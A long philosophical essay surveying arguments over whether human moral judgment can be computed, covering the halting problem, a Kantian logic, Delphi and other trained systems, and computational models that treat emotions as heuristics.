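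Seo and Thorson still treat moral rules as computable procedures. They point out that people may follow rules they are not conscious of, as when they recognise a letter A. Like McDowell, they draw on Wittgenstein, and they argue that a community has to decide whether someone has followed a rule correctly, which is a problem when there is no agreed community to ask. But they assume without proof that human moral reasoning is computational. This is reasonable if the brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle simulate, but someone who rejects that premise will not accept the inference from brain to algorithm.

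### The drone that might never decide

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, tries to show a mathematical barrier. He relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing's 1936 work made famous. Turing's reasoning implies that no program can tell correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run for ever.

If such a checker existed, we could write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. Contrary runs for ever if the checker predicts that the program would finish, and stops otherwise. If we give Contrary its own text, it runs for ever when the checker predicts that it will finish, and finishes when the checker predicts that it won't. The checker is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

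Passamonti applies this to a military drone that has learned from data that it should destroy military targets (aircraft first), minimise collateral damage, and respect international law. The drone decides to strike an airbase and locks its course, but civilians then gather at the site. It has to decide again, and if its program never reaches an answer, it will carry out the strike by default. Passamonti imagines a second machine that confirms in advance that the drone will reach a decision. He argues that the halting problem rules out such a machine. He concludes that the drone is not a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to decide in all circumstances and in time.

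This argument goes wrong because Turing's result rules out only a checker that works for every possible program. We can often prove that a particular program will finish, such as one that tests two options against three commitments and then stops. An engineer can also add a timer that aborts the strike if the program has no answer within two seconds. Passamonti might say that such an abort is not a real decision, but a soldier who follows a standing order to hold fire when in doubt seems to act responsibly. Even without a timer, a computer with limited memory can be in only a finite number of states. If it returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat the same steps forever, so a large enough checker could in principle detect whether it will finish.

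Passamonti puts much of the blame on our inability to understand what a machine has learned from data. But it can be easy to prove that a system will reach a decision even when it is hard to predict which one. Many neural networks, for example, carry out a fixed number of steps for each answer, whatever they have learned.

He also assumes that a human operator in the same position would always reach a decision, if only to carry on. But people sometimes freeze, and if moral agency requires a guarantee of deciding in every circumstance, it is doubtful that any human being has it. Passamonti concedes that many of the drone's decisions may be computable, and says only that no one can know beforehand which ones.

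Some moral questions are undecidable in a sense. One example is how to apply the principle that it is wrong to start any program that will ever do harm, however far in the future. The principle is simple to state, but no algorithm could apply it correctly to every program, and as far as anyone knows, no person could either. But the cases people actually judge are finite, and so are their brains, so undecidability gives no reason to think that algorithms can't reproduce human verdicts. Computation time is a more serious concern, and some results about it do not depend on the halting problem.

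### A logic for Kant's universal law

A recent formal system shows how much rules can settle and where people still have to use judgment. Kant held that a person should act only on a maxim, or personal principle, that she could will as a universal law. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns this into a logic. A maxim pairs an act with a purpose. To test a maxim, we suppose that everyone who has that purpose performs that act, and that the agent acts on her maxim in the resulting world. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible.

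In Olson's main example, Karli considers making a false promise to repay her friend Jan, in order to get money to travel. The system receives three facts about the world:

1. At least one other person wants money to travel.
2. Promising to repay gets a person money only if the other party believes the promise.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

If everyone who wanted travel money made false promises, then by the first fact there would be at least one false promise. By the third, nobody would then believe promises to repay, and by the second, such promises would not get anyone money. Karli therefore wills a world in which her promise does not get her money, but in acting on her maxim she also wills that it does. This is a contradiction, so the maxim is impermissible. The system derives this verdict without a premise that lying is wrong. It also rules out murdering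 a rival to get a job, and gaining leisure by never helping others.

The logic judges an act by the maxim it belongs to, rather than weighing its features one at a time. Cutting someone with a knife is impermissible if the aim is to get her job, but permissible if she is a willing patient and the aim is to save her life, since surgery would still save lives if every surgeon operated for that purpose. This is a small counterexample to the claim that a formula can only weigh features separately and add up the results.

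The facts Olson supplies are cruder than the logic. Taken literally, the third fact implies that one false promise anywhere would stop everyone from believing any promise to repay, so even honest borrowers could not raise money. Olson recognises that an occasional broken promise does not end the practice of promising, and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most".

A harder difficulty is that someone has to state the maxim before the logic can be applied, and an act has many true descriptions. If the system receives the murder as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", it may fail to classify it as wrong. Olson grants that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgment, as the Kantian philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill have argued. McDowell gives much the same role to the virtuous person's sense of what is salient. J.'s neighbour could truthfully say that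 he took a diving course for fun, and that maxim would probably pass. To find the fault, one has to describe him as leaving out a man who had just done a day's unpaid work for him. Olson's logic does not pick out that description, but a second algorithm might, perhaps one trained on a large number of human moral verdicts.

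## Machines trained on human moral verdicts

Olson's logic can give a verdict only after someone has described the act. A program can instead learn from cases paired with the verdicts people reached, adjusting its settings until its outputs match those verdicts. If it then gives the verdicts people would give on new cases, it is a counterexample to the claim that no algorithm can reproduce intuitive moral judgment. It can do this without disapproving of anything, since a system can represent an attitude without having it.

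### Killing, letting die and refusing treatment

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks on cases of killing and letting die. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Each case specified who did what to whom, often with a motive or a consequence, as in "Jill kills Jack in self-defence". The network classified each case as acceptable or unacceptable. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) reports that the training verdicts came from 60 college students and that the network extended them to new cases with some accuracy.

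Guarini explored Dancy's suggestion that networks could show how people judge without principles. He concluded that some classification is possible without them. But people also reclassify cases, for instance when they notice they have treated two similar ones differently, and he thought principles explain this better. He had also reduced each case to a few relevant facts, so the network did not have to find them in a messy situation.

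The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson wanted a program to learn principles that people could read. They started from the theory of W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties, none of which always overrides the others. One of their systems dealt with cases in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. Ethicists scored each option from −2 to +2 on respecting autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good, and stated which option was right. From four such cases, the program learned the rule that the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good.

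A person could apply that rule, so in this tiny domain the ethicists' verdicts could be codified once the scores were assigned. But assigning them takes moral judgment, such as deciding whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous. Graff objects that in systems like this humans do most of the ethical reasoning. The Andersons' later program, GenEth, covers other domains, including driving. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that any such program faces a problem about what its principles mean. A strict definition of "harm" leads to mechanical verdicts, a loose one leaves loopholes, and a program that learned the meaning from human behaviour would copy human failings.

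Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that an act is not wrong just because ethicists condemn it. Ethicists often disagree, and their intuitions are not very different from other people's. This is a good reason not to treat the Andersons' programs as moral authorities, but it does not affect whether an algorithm can reproduce the ethicists' verdicts, since those could be mistaken and still follow a pattern.

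### Delphi

Delphi was a much larger test. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe training the program on 1.7 million items based on moral judgments by crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Many of the situations came from the advice column *Dear Abby* and from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The researchers turned each judgment into several items, so the number of separate judgments was much smaller than 1.7 million. For example, one judgment produced both "It is kind to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi was trained to accept, and the same statement with "rude" in place of "kind", which it was trained to reject.

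The researchers built Delphi on a language model, a neural network with 11 billion adjustable numbers that was trained on large amounts of text. They first trained it on questions about everyday common sense. Judging whether a child may touch an electric socket with a coin, for instance, depends on knowing what would happen. Delphi takes a short description of an act and classifies it as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual). It also produces a phrase such as "It's rude".

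Its best-known result is 92.8% accuracy on items held back from training, the average of 91.2% for free answers and 94.3% for yes-or-no answers. Three crowdworkers judged accuracy by voting on whether each answer was plausible. Scores vary more when the answers are compared automatically with the original labels. The table includes results for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, after it was shown 30 examples.

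| Task | Delphi | GPT-3 | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Bad or not bad | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Agree or disagree with a moral statement | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |

Delphi gets about one case in five wrong when choosing among three classes. Jiang and colleagues reply that the line between good and discretionary is often unclear, as with eating apples. That is fair, but on the easier task a program that always answered "not bad" would be right about two-thirds of the time.

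Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 items. The underlying model had already processed a great deal of text about human life, so this result doesn't show that 1,400 examples are enough to teach morality from nothing. But it fits Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument that the verdicts people learn from examples must follow some pattern.

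Delphi also responds to combinations of features. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Pleasing a child is usually good, so a fixed bonus for it would not explain these answers well. The researchers wrote 259 situations that add context to simple acts. Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly, compared with at most 75.4% for GPT-3. The added context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, though the size of the change matched in only 74.5% of cases. Like Olson's logic, Delphi seems to do more than add up separately weighted features.

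### Small changes of wording

The researchers put Delphi online, and the public sent it more than four million queries. Some of the answers were odd. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, gives the example of buying Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi rated spending $15 as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as "wasteful".

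Delphi made a more serious error about genocide. It classified "mass genocide" and "mass genocide in the name of the greater good" as bad, but "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. No competent speaker would think the change of wording mattered. Delphi's accuracy on ordinary items did not reveal this problem, because the researchers took their test items from the same sources as the training items.

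Jiang and colleagues tested wording more systematically by combining 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in sentences such as "Poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these sentences, but only 0.2% when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right". Some of this difference may be sensible, because the first wording can be read as describing how the world is. But Delphi rejected some rights for homeless people and people from North Korea even with the second wording, which is harder to justify.

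The researchers then built a hybrid system that checks Delphi's answers against each other. It rewords the query, splits it into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules, including a rule against killing, and looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest conflicts. For the genocide query, the neutral verdict conflicts with most of the others, so the system discards it. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of morally charged queries from the public, but 2.0% less accurate on the original data. Delphi alone therefore predicted ordinary verdicts slightly better than it did with stated principles added. This fits the view that such verdicts are computable but hard to codify, although ten rules are very few and rewording the queries may introduce errors.

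### Whose verdicts, and about what?

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), an early critique of the project, points out that many of Delphi's verdicts are not about morality. Delphi answered "It's bad" to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy", but drinking it would be unwise, not immoral. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues defend their broad selection by citing psychologists who see no coherent distinction between moral and conventional norms. That may justify including rudeness, but not allergies. An unknown part of Delphi's accuracy therefore comes from predicting advice about health and prudence.

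In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) stress that Delphi responds to short texts, not situations. They cite an experiment in which people chose differently in a moral dilemma depending on whether they read about it or acted it out in virtual reality. Someone who thinks that gestalt intuition needs the whole scene could therefore accept Delphi's results. The crowdworkers also read only a line or two, so Delphi reproduces what people think of a sentence, which gives them much less information than J.'s neighbour had at lunch.

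Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral verdicts. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the truth. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, since we cannot measure the answer to a moral question as we can weigh an ox. They add that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a machine trained on those views could reproduce them. A non-cognitivist can agree with all this and still hold that what people approve of is an ordinary fact, which a program might predict.

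But majority opinion may be inconsistent even when each person's opinions are consistent. Suppose that Mara thinks it is wrong to copy a film but fine to copy a textbook, Nils thinks the opposite, and Omar thinks both are fine. A majority then holds that copying a film is fine, and a majority holds that copying a textbook is fine, but a majority (Mara and Nils) also holds that at least one of these acts is wrong. Some of the inconsistency of a system trained on many people's verdicts may therefore come from pooling them. A system trained on one person's verdicts would be a better test of whether an individual's intuitions follow a pattern.

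Critics mainly complain that Delphi prescribes, while its makers claim only to describe. Non-cognitivists distinguish between reporting an attitude and expressing it. The training data can support the report "Most American crowdworkers would call this rude", but Delphi's outputs have the form "It's rude", which a person would use to express disapproval. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on how to live. Talat and colleagues think that such a system would be unsafe however accurate it became, because nobody can argue with it or hold it responsible.

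### General language models

Later language models learned a good deal about moral verdicts without special training. On Delphi's test, GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 79.5% without seeing any examples, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap that models need explicit moral teaching. That conclusion may be premature, because GPT-3 rose to 82.8% after seeing 30 examples. Part of GPT-4's shortfall probably came from unfamiliarity with the test's labels rather than a poorer grasp of what people condemn.

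In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with the average human ratings. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. A correlation this high is easier to achieve when the scenarios range from kind acts to terrible crimes. It also doesn't show how much people disagree with one another, since the human ratings were averages.

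Models' agreement with people is less impressive when a test varies the wording. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They first compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did, and were more altruistic in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In a second experiment, most of the models, unlike people, also leaned toward answering "no", whichever choice "no" stood for. A model might advise against doing something and, when asked about not doing it, advise against that too.

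The researchers compared language models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced these biases to that training. So the biases probably do not reflect a part of human moral judgment that resists computation. The researchers tested models from 2024, and later training may have removed these biases or produced new ones. Even if it has, a single agreement figure is not enough, because a system can match people closely on one wording of a question and differ from them on another.

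### Microscopes and weather models

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, argue that what we can expect of a moral machine depends on what we think moral judgments are. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, a machine might work like a microscope and detect wrongs that people miss. But we could check its answers only against our own considered judgments, so it would be hard to tell a discovery from a malfunction. If there are no such facts, they think the machine should be more like a weather model, using certain inputs to predict human verdicts.

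Non-cognitivists would say that a machine needs something like emotions or desires to make moral judgments, and not just predict them. Internalists, who think that sincere moral judgments necessarily motivate, would say that the machine must be motivated by its verdicts. They often say that psychopaths who can tell right from wrong but do not care make moral judgments only in inverted commas, and they could say the same of Delphi. Frank and Klincewicz conclude that the easiest machine to build would have belief-like judgments that need not motivate it or correspond to any moral facts.

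The best reply comes from their own paper. They concede that simulating human judgment is compatible with every metaethical view, so cognitivists and non-cognitivists can agree on how well Delphi predicts verdicts. Their reason for thinking that beliefs are easier to build is also out of date. They were thinking of programs that manipulate sentences and symbols, but Delphi's designers did not have to decide whether the verdicts they collected were beliefs or attitudes.

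Engineering can partly meet even the demand that moral judgments motivate action. Jiang and colleagues connected Delphi to a program that writes stories. The program proposed five next sentences, and the system normally kept the one that Delphi scored best. Human readers rated the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher on measures such as care and fairness than those from the best alternative method. Delphi's verdicts thus affected what the combined system did. An internalist will reply, plausibly, that a filter is not a motive, but she then has to explain what a motive adds besides a reliable effect on action.

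### The argument from moral sensitivity

Graff argues that trained systems lack moral sensitivity, the practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter and how. Suppose an elderly patient refuses his medicine, and a care robot could tell his family. The right choice depends on how clearly he is thinking and whether his relatives are overbearing, which may show in a tone of voice or in how often they visit. Following McDowell and other philosophers influenced by Aristotle, Graff thinks no finite list of rules could cover everything that might matter.

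Graff accepts that neural networks do not need such a list, but he objects that any set of examples can be continued in many ways, as in Wittgenstein's case of the pupil who adds 2. People continue moral examples alike because they share a biology and an upbringing. A child who has done wrong hears an explanation and may be asked how she would feel, while a network receives only a label such as "wrong". Graff compares the danger to the errors of image classifiers, which may label a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small for people to notice. Delphi's answers about genocide suggest that the comparison is apt.

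Graff argues that training on more examples may not solve the problem. On his account, this has worked for images and text because a designer can give the network the whole input, but a moral situation may include years of shared memories, which are much harder to record. He also argues that we could not tell whether retraining had worked. When we correct a person, her reply and manner give us some evidence that she has understood, whereas a network gives us only more verdicts, which might go wrong again in the next unfamiliar case.

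Current chatbots weaken this second argument. If a user explains what was wrong with a chatbot's answer, offers an analogy or asks it to consider the patient's point of view, it will revise the answer and give reasons. Graff could reply that such models learned from human text and would produce convincing reasons whether or not they had any moral sensitivity. That makes their reasons weak evidence of moral sensitivity, but it does not show that they lack it. A better test would be to change one fact about the patient or his family at a time, as in the 259 situations written for Delphi, and see whether the verdicts change as a sensitive person's would.

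Graff's point about memories is stronger, but it concerns the information the system has been given. A human nurse on her first day does not know the family's history either, and may misjudge whether to call them. If she does better than the robot after a year on the ward, we would have to give the robot a record of the same year before concluding that her skill is beyond any algorithm. Graff himself thinks machines could make moral decisions in limited public domains where personal relationships matter less.

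## Computational models: emotions as fast approximations

A system like Delphi can match many human verdicts without reaching them the way people do, whereas the reply that emotions are quick, rough calculations is about how people reach their verdicts. Nobody has the time or information to work out the best thing to do in every situation, so a creature that must still act needs procedures that require little of either and usually give an acceptable answer. Such procedures should run automatically on a few conspicuous features and go wrong in unusual cases. Moral emotions seem to fit this description. If so, the speed and obscurity of feelings, which made moral judgment look unlike computation, are signs of a particular kind of computation.

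### Too many plans to compare

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies complexity theory, the study of how many steps a problem takes to solve, to moral decisions. Stenseke starts with a customer choosing ingredients at a salad bar. If their tastes simply added up, she could walk past once and take everything she liked. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still be disgusting together. To be sure of the best salad, she has to imagine every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take her about 34 years at one per second.

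Plans of action combine in the same way. Suppose a man wants to help his elderly father. He could move in with him, hire a carer, call the doctor, tell his sister, or do any combination of these. The effects interact, since a carer might be a relief to the father if his son lives elsewhere but an insult if his son has just moved in. With n possible actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets to compare, so these four give 15. Order may matter too, since the sister might welcome being told about the carer beforehand but resent being told afterwards, and counting each order separately gives 64 plans.

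| Possible actions | Plans if order does not matter | Plans if order matters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 billion billion |

These counts understate the difficulty, because they assume that an oracle tells the man how well each plan would turn out. Real people also have to predict the results, which is itself hard. Stenseke concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible, and suggests that similar limits may constrain human moral thinking. A brain cannot try out a billion plans either, so these results don't favour intuition over algorithms. If people handle complicated decisions tolerably well, they must be doing something other than an exhaustive search.

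However, these results concern the worst case. With four actions, the man could compare all 15 plans by hand. And if the values of different combinations followed no pattern, no shortcut would help, since the customer could imagine a thousand salads and learn nothing about the remaining billion. Shortcuts help when there are many options and the world is fairly regular. Moral life is plausibly like that, because most blows hurt and most broken promises let somebody down. This gives us reason to expect people to use shortcuts of some sort, but not yet to think that those shortcuts are emotions.

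### Answering an easier question

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in 2002 that many mental shortcuts work by attribute substitution, in which a person who wants to assess one attribute assesses an easier one instead. Someone who wonders how likely a plane is to crash may go by how easily she can remember a crash. This often works, because common events tend to be easy to remember. It fails for plane crashes because newspapers report nearly all of them.

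Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, extended the idea to morality in *Moral Heuristics* (2005). He suggests, for example, that people decide how severely to punish an act by how outrageous they find it. One of his best examples is a study in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars. With the first car's airbag, a driver had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. With the second car's, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill the driver. Most people chose the first car, even though it nearly doubled their risk of death. Sunstein thinks people are especially averse to betrayal by things meant to protect them. That aversion is sensible toward bodyguards, but it leads people to make worse choices about airbags.

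Staying alive is an uncontroversial goal, so we can measure the mistake exactly, at 0.99 percentage points. It is much harder to measure how far outrage misjudges a fair punishment. Sunstein knows that calling a moral intuition a mistake can beg the question against people who share it, so he tries to rely only on weak moral assumptions.

In 2010, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman argued that moral wrongness itself is hard to detect directly on most theories of what it is. Nobody can foresee all the consequences that might make an act wrong, or ask everyone whether they could accept the rules it breaks. People may therefore judge wrongness by something more accessible, such as how bad they feel when they imagine the act. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on any one theory of wrongness. But Ayer would deny that there is a harder question about wrongness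 for the feeling to replace.

Another psychologist, Gerd Gigerenzer, objects to the assumption that shortcuts are second best. In 1999 he, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein tested a rule called take-the-best on 20 sets of real data on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates. To guess which of two schools has more dropouts, the rule checks the available clues in order of reliability and bases its guess on the first one that distinguishes the schools. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. On the data used to set up both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%, because regression had fitted more of the chance patterns in the original sample.

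Gigerenzer also likes the example of a fielder who catches a high ball by running so that his angle of gaze to the ball stays constant. He reaches the right place without estimating where the ball will land. If moral emotions work like this, it may be a mistake to ask what quantity they estimate, but we would still need to know what counts as success. The researchers who compared heuristics with regression had a standard of success because they could look up the dropout rates.

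### Guilt as evidence of wrongdoing

In *No Need to Get Emotional?*, the philosopher András Szigeti argues that emotions are heuristics for detecting value. Someone who feels guilty about a remark will usually conclude quickly that she should not have made it, which takes less effort than reviewing everything that bears on whether it was wrong. Szigeti supports the theory with research on risk. People regard activities associated with cancer as riskier than those associated with less dreaded harms such as accidents, and they rely more on their feelings when short of time.

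Szigeti distinguishes two ways an emotion could be involved. A frightened person might treat the fear itself as evidence of danger, or the fear might make her fall back on some other shortcut, such as judging by the first example that comes to mind. Szigeti thinks both happen, but that the emotion itself is an approximation only in the first case. The reply therefore depends on cases in which people consult their feelings, and gets less support from cases in which feelings merely make people think less carefully.

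Guilt sometimes comes after reflection, as when a man works out that he has cheated a colleague and only then feels bad. Szigeti says that this guilt supports the judgment. Critics object that this counts the same evidence twice, since the facts that led the man to his judgment are also the facts he feels guilty about. In later work Szigeti answers that feelings and judgments detect different properties. Fear detects what is fearsome, while calm judgment detects what is dangerous. A large hairy spider can be fearsome and harmless, but most fearsome things are dangerous, so fear remains useful evidence even for someone who has already read about spiders. This is a good answer when the fear arises independently, but it is less convincing about the man's guilt, which comes from his judgment and so isn't a second piece of evidence for it.

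The theory's main advantage is that it predicts where feelings will go wrong. If guilt developed to deal with one person visibly hurting someone nearby, it should work poorly when thousands of people each contribute a little to a distant harm. That seems right, as few drivers feel guilty about their share of a city's air pollution. Szigeti therefore denies that emotions are the final authority on value, though he accepts that they may often be more reliable than reflection.

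### A stored value for pushing people

Szigeti's theory leaves open how a feeling comes to carry information about an act. Cushman explains this with his two learning algorithms, and Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, offers a closely related account. The planning algorithm is called model-based. The model-free one updates its stored value for each type of action by the rule

V ← V + α(r − V).

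Here V is the stored value of an action, r is the reward or punishment that just followed it, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The prediction error, r − V, measures how much better or worse things went than expected. In Cushman's example, someone who expects 1.3 and receives 2.0 raises the stored value to 1.5, which implies a learning rate of just under 0.3.

Suppose a child starts with no feelings about pushing people, so V is 0. Her learning rate is 0.3, and each push brings a punishment of −1. After the first push, V is −0.3. The second punishment is 0.7 worse than she expected, so V falls by 0.21 to −0.51. It reaches about −0.83 after five punishments and −0.97 after ten. She does not have to remember any of these occasions, because V summarises them in a single number.

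That number doesn't represent what pushing leads to. If she stands on the footbridge as an adult, the stored value of pushing a man is still about −0.97, whatever pushing would achieve today. Flipping a switch has no such history, so its value is near 0. A planner who counted only deaths would treat the two cases alike. Cushman compares the stored value to the habits of laboratory rats. Under some conditions, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food keeps pressing it even when it is too full to want food. Under other conditions it stops, which suggests that rats can also plan.

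Stored values depend on context, so swinging a hammer can be good when the target is a nail and bad when it is a shin. They can also attach to mental actions, such as deciding to apply a rule. According to *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, earlier studies found that people come to rely more on following moral rules or on weighing costs and benefits, depending on which has led to better outcomes. A person may therefore reason explicitly about consequences partly out of learned habit.

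Hardly anyone has pushed a man off a bridge, so the relevant value must come from somewhere else. Cushman and Crockett mention playground fights, films and warnings from parents. Crockett adds that the planning system can train the habitual one with imagined experiences, which would allow reasoning to change feelings gradually. But with the numbers above, two pushes with a reward of +1 each, real or imagined, would raise the child's stored value from −0.97 to just above zero. An aversion to violence seems unlikely to disappear that quickly, so a realistic learning rate is probably lower, or imagined experiences count for less.

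Both of Cushman's systems involve values, so he does not think that one is emotional and the other rational. One system attaches values to actions and the other to outcomes. Even a planner who knows that five is more than one has no reason to save anybody unless she cares about people's lives. Cushman proposes that what earlier psychologists called an emotional response to pushing is better described as a negative value of the action. He also warns that values and emotions differ. The figure of −0.97 might represent how bad pushing seems, but it leaves out the racing heart and the urge to step back.

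The footbridge case is in one respect an awkward example for the reply, because comparing one death with five takes almost no effort, so people who refuse to push are not saving themselves a long calculation. According to the model, stored values come to mind even when they aren't needed, because the habit formed in situations where the consequences were harder to work out. Crockett says such mechanisms provide useful heuristics when a planner would have too many branches to search.

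### Adding up the votes

Crockett includes a third system, called Pavlovian, which makes people hold back reflexively when they expect something horrible. In models of this sort the three systems each vote for an action. The votes are added up and turned into a probability of acting. To see how this works, give each action a total score x, with doing nothing at 0, and let

probability of acting = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ).

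Suppose planning gives both pushing and switching a score of +0.8 for the lives saved, and the reflex takes 0.2 off each. The stored value takes another 0.97 off pushing and nothing off switching. Pushing then has a total of −0.37 and a probability of 32%, while switching has a total of 0.6 and a probability of 77%. These numbers are invented and were chosen to give a plausible result. The approach has the same weakness, because a theorist with three scores to adjust can reproduce many patterns of judgment after seeing them.

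Both accounts are also meant to explain why people object more to killing someone as a means than as a side effect, even without physical contact. In one version of the trolley problem, a switch opens a trapdoor and drops a man from a footbridge into the trolley's path. People judge this worse than diverting the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person. Crockett suggests that people flinch from thinking about horrible outcomes and so give less weight to everything that follows from them. Suppose saving five is worth +5, one death is worth −1, and flinching halves the weight of the death and anything that depends on it. On the side track, the rescue does not depend on the death, so the total is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the trapdoor case it does, so the total is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

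Cushman's explanation is that using someone as a means requires adopting the subgoal of harming him, and adopting that subgoal has usually ended badly in the past. The two explanations should be distinguishable, because Crockett's implies that people discount deaths on the side track and Cushman's does not. If people do discount those deaths, adding a second person there should affect their judgments less than a full count of deaths would predict.

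Critics point out that people learn to dislike many actions that they do not consider wrong. After ten burns, touching a hot stove would also have a stored value of −0.97, so something else must distinguish moral aversions from others. They also say there is little evidence for an obvious prediction of the model, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments. Cushman accepts that some aversions have another origin. The aversion to sex between siblings, for instance, seems to depend partly on an evolved response to having grown up together.

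### What sets a feeling off

The update rule applies only after something has classified an act as pushing a person. Other models focus on what a feeling responds to. The best known among computer scientists is the OCC model, named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, who published it in 1988. It distinguishes 22 types of emotion on this basis. Distress is displeasure at an event, and reproach is disapproval of what someone else has done. Anger combines the two. If J. was angry with his neighbour, he disapproved of the neighbour's behaviour and was displeased to have missed the diving course.

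*One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) expresses several of these emotions in a quantified modal logic, which can represent "every", "some" and what somebody believes. In the standard OCC model, one agent admires another's action if they believe the action is good. A program can then deduce who admires whom from a list of beliefs. The logic captures real differences between admiration, distress and anger, which should surprise anyone who thinks emotions are too shapeless to appear in a formula.

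However, it does not help the reply much. The OCC model treats being pleased or displeased as an undefined starting point, so the logic cannot explain why an event pleases anyone. And if admiring an action requires already believing that it is good, the moral verdict comes before the emotion, so the emotion cannot be a shortcut to the verdict. The definition is a better fit for the man who worked out that he had cheated his colleague than for a reader who dislikes J.'s neighbour before she can say why.

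John Mikhail's theory of moral grammar, which compares moral intuition to people's unspoken knowledge of grammar, starts at an earlier step, with the description of a case. In his model, the mind first works out the order of events and what caused what. It then identifies which effects were good or bad, and which bad effects were means to the agent's goal and which were side effects. Finally, it applies a few rules, similar to those of criminal and tort law, that forbid acts such as intentional battery. Pushing the man is battery because it involves touching him harmfully without his consent, and it is the means of stopping the trolley. Turning the switch kills someone as a side effect of a rescue, which the rules permit if the good outweighs the bad and there is no better alternative.

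Mikhail also draws on legal rules about risk. Suppose a man runs onto a railway line to save a child. In 1915 the lawyer Henry Terry proposed a calculus for such cases with five factors: how likely the man is to be killed, how valuable his life is, how valuable the child's life is, how likely he is to save the child by running, and how likely the child is to die if he doesn't run. People often have a firm intuition about whether such a risk was reasonable without having considered any of these factors separately.

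Mikhail's theory could be entirely correct even if emotions never influenced moral verdicts, since they might only follow from them. It also challenges theories that put emotions first. If a bad feeling leads people to condemn the push but not the switch, some earlier process must already have distinguished the two, and that process does much of what Mikhail's rules do. Cushman agrees that the feeling must depend on a detailed representation of the act, including its goals. Crockett objects that moral grammar does not explain how acts and outcomes get their values, or how the mind combines these values into a verdict. She suggests that planning begins by building a structure like Mikhail's. If so, the theories fit together quite well, with the grammar describing the act and learning assigning it a value.

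### Agreements nobody had time to negotiate

Unlike these models, *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) includes an account of what moral value is. It starts from the idea that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that benefit them all. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate together. Since this is hardly ever practical, people imagine how the negotiation would go, or apply rules that earlier negotiations would have produced.

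In simple cases, the ideal bargain maximises the product of the parties' gains, according to a formula the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Levine and colleagues imagine two people dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all the tokens to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first would never agree to it. If the first person gets k tokens, the product of the gains is k × 2(10 − k). This reaches its maximum of 50 when k is 5, so the theory predicts an equal split of the tokens. When two people divide resources in laboratory games, their agreements come close to Nash's solution, and they think the results are fair.

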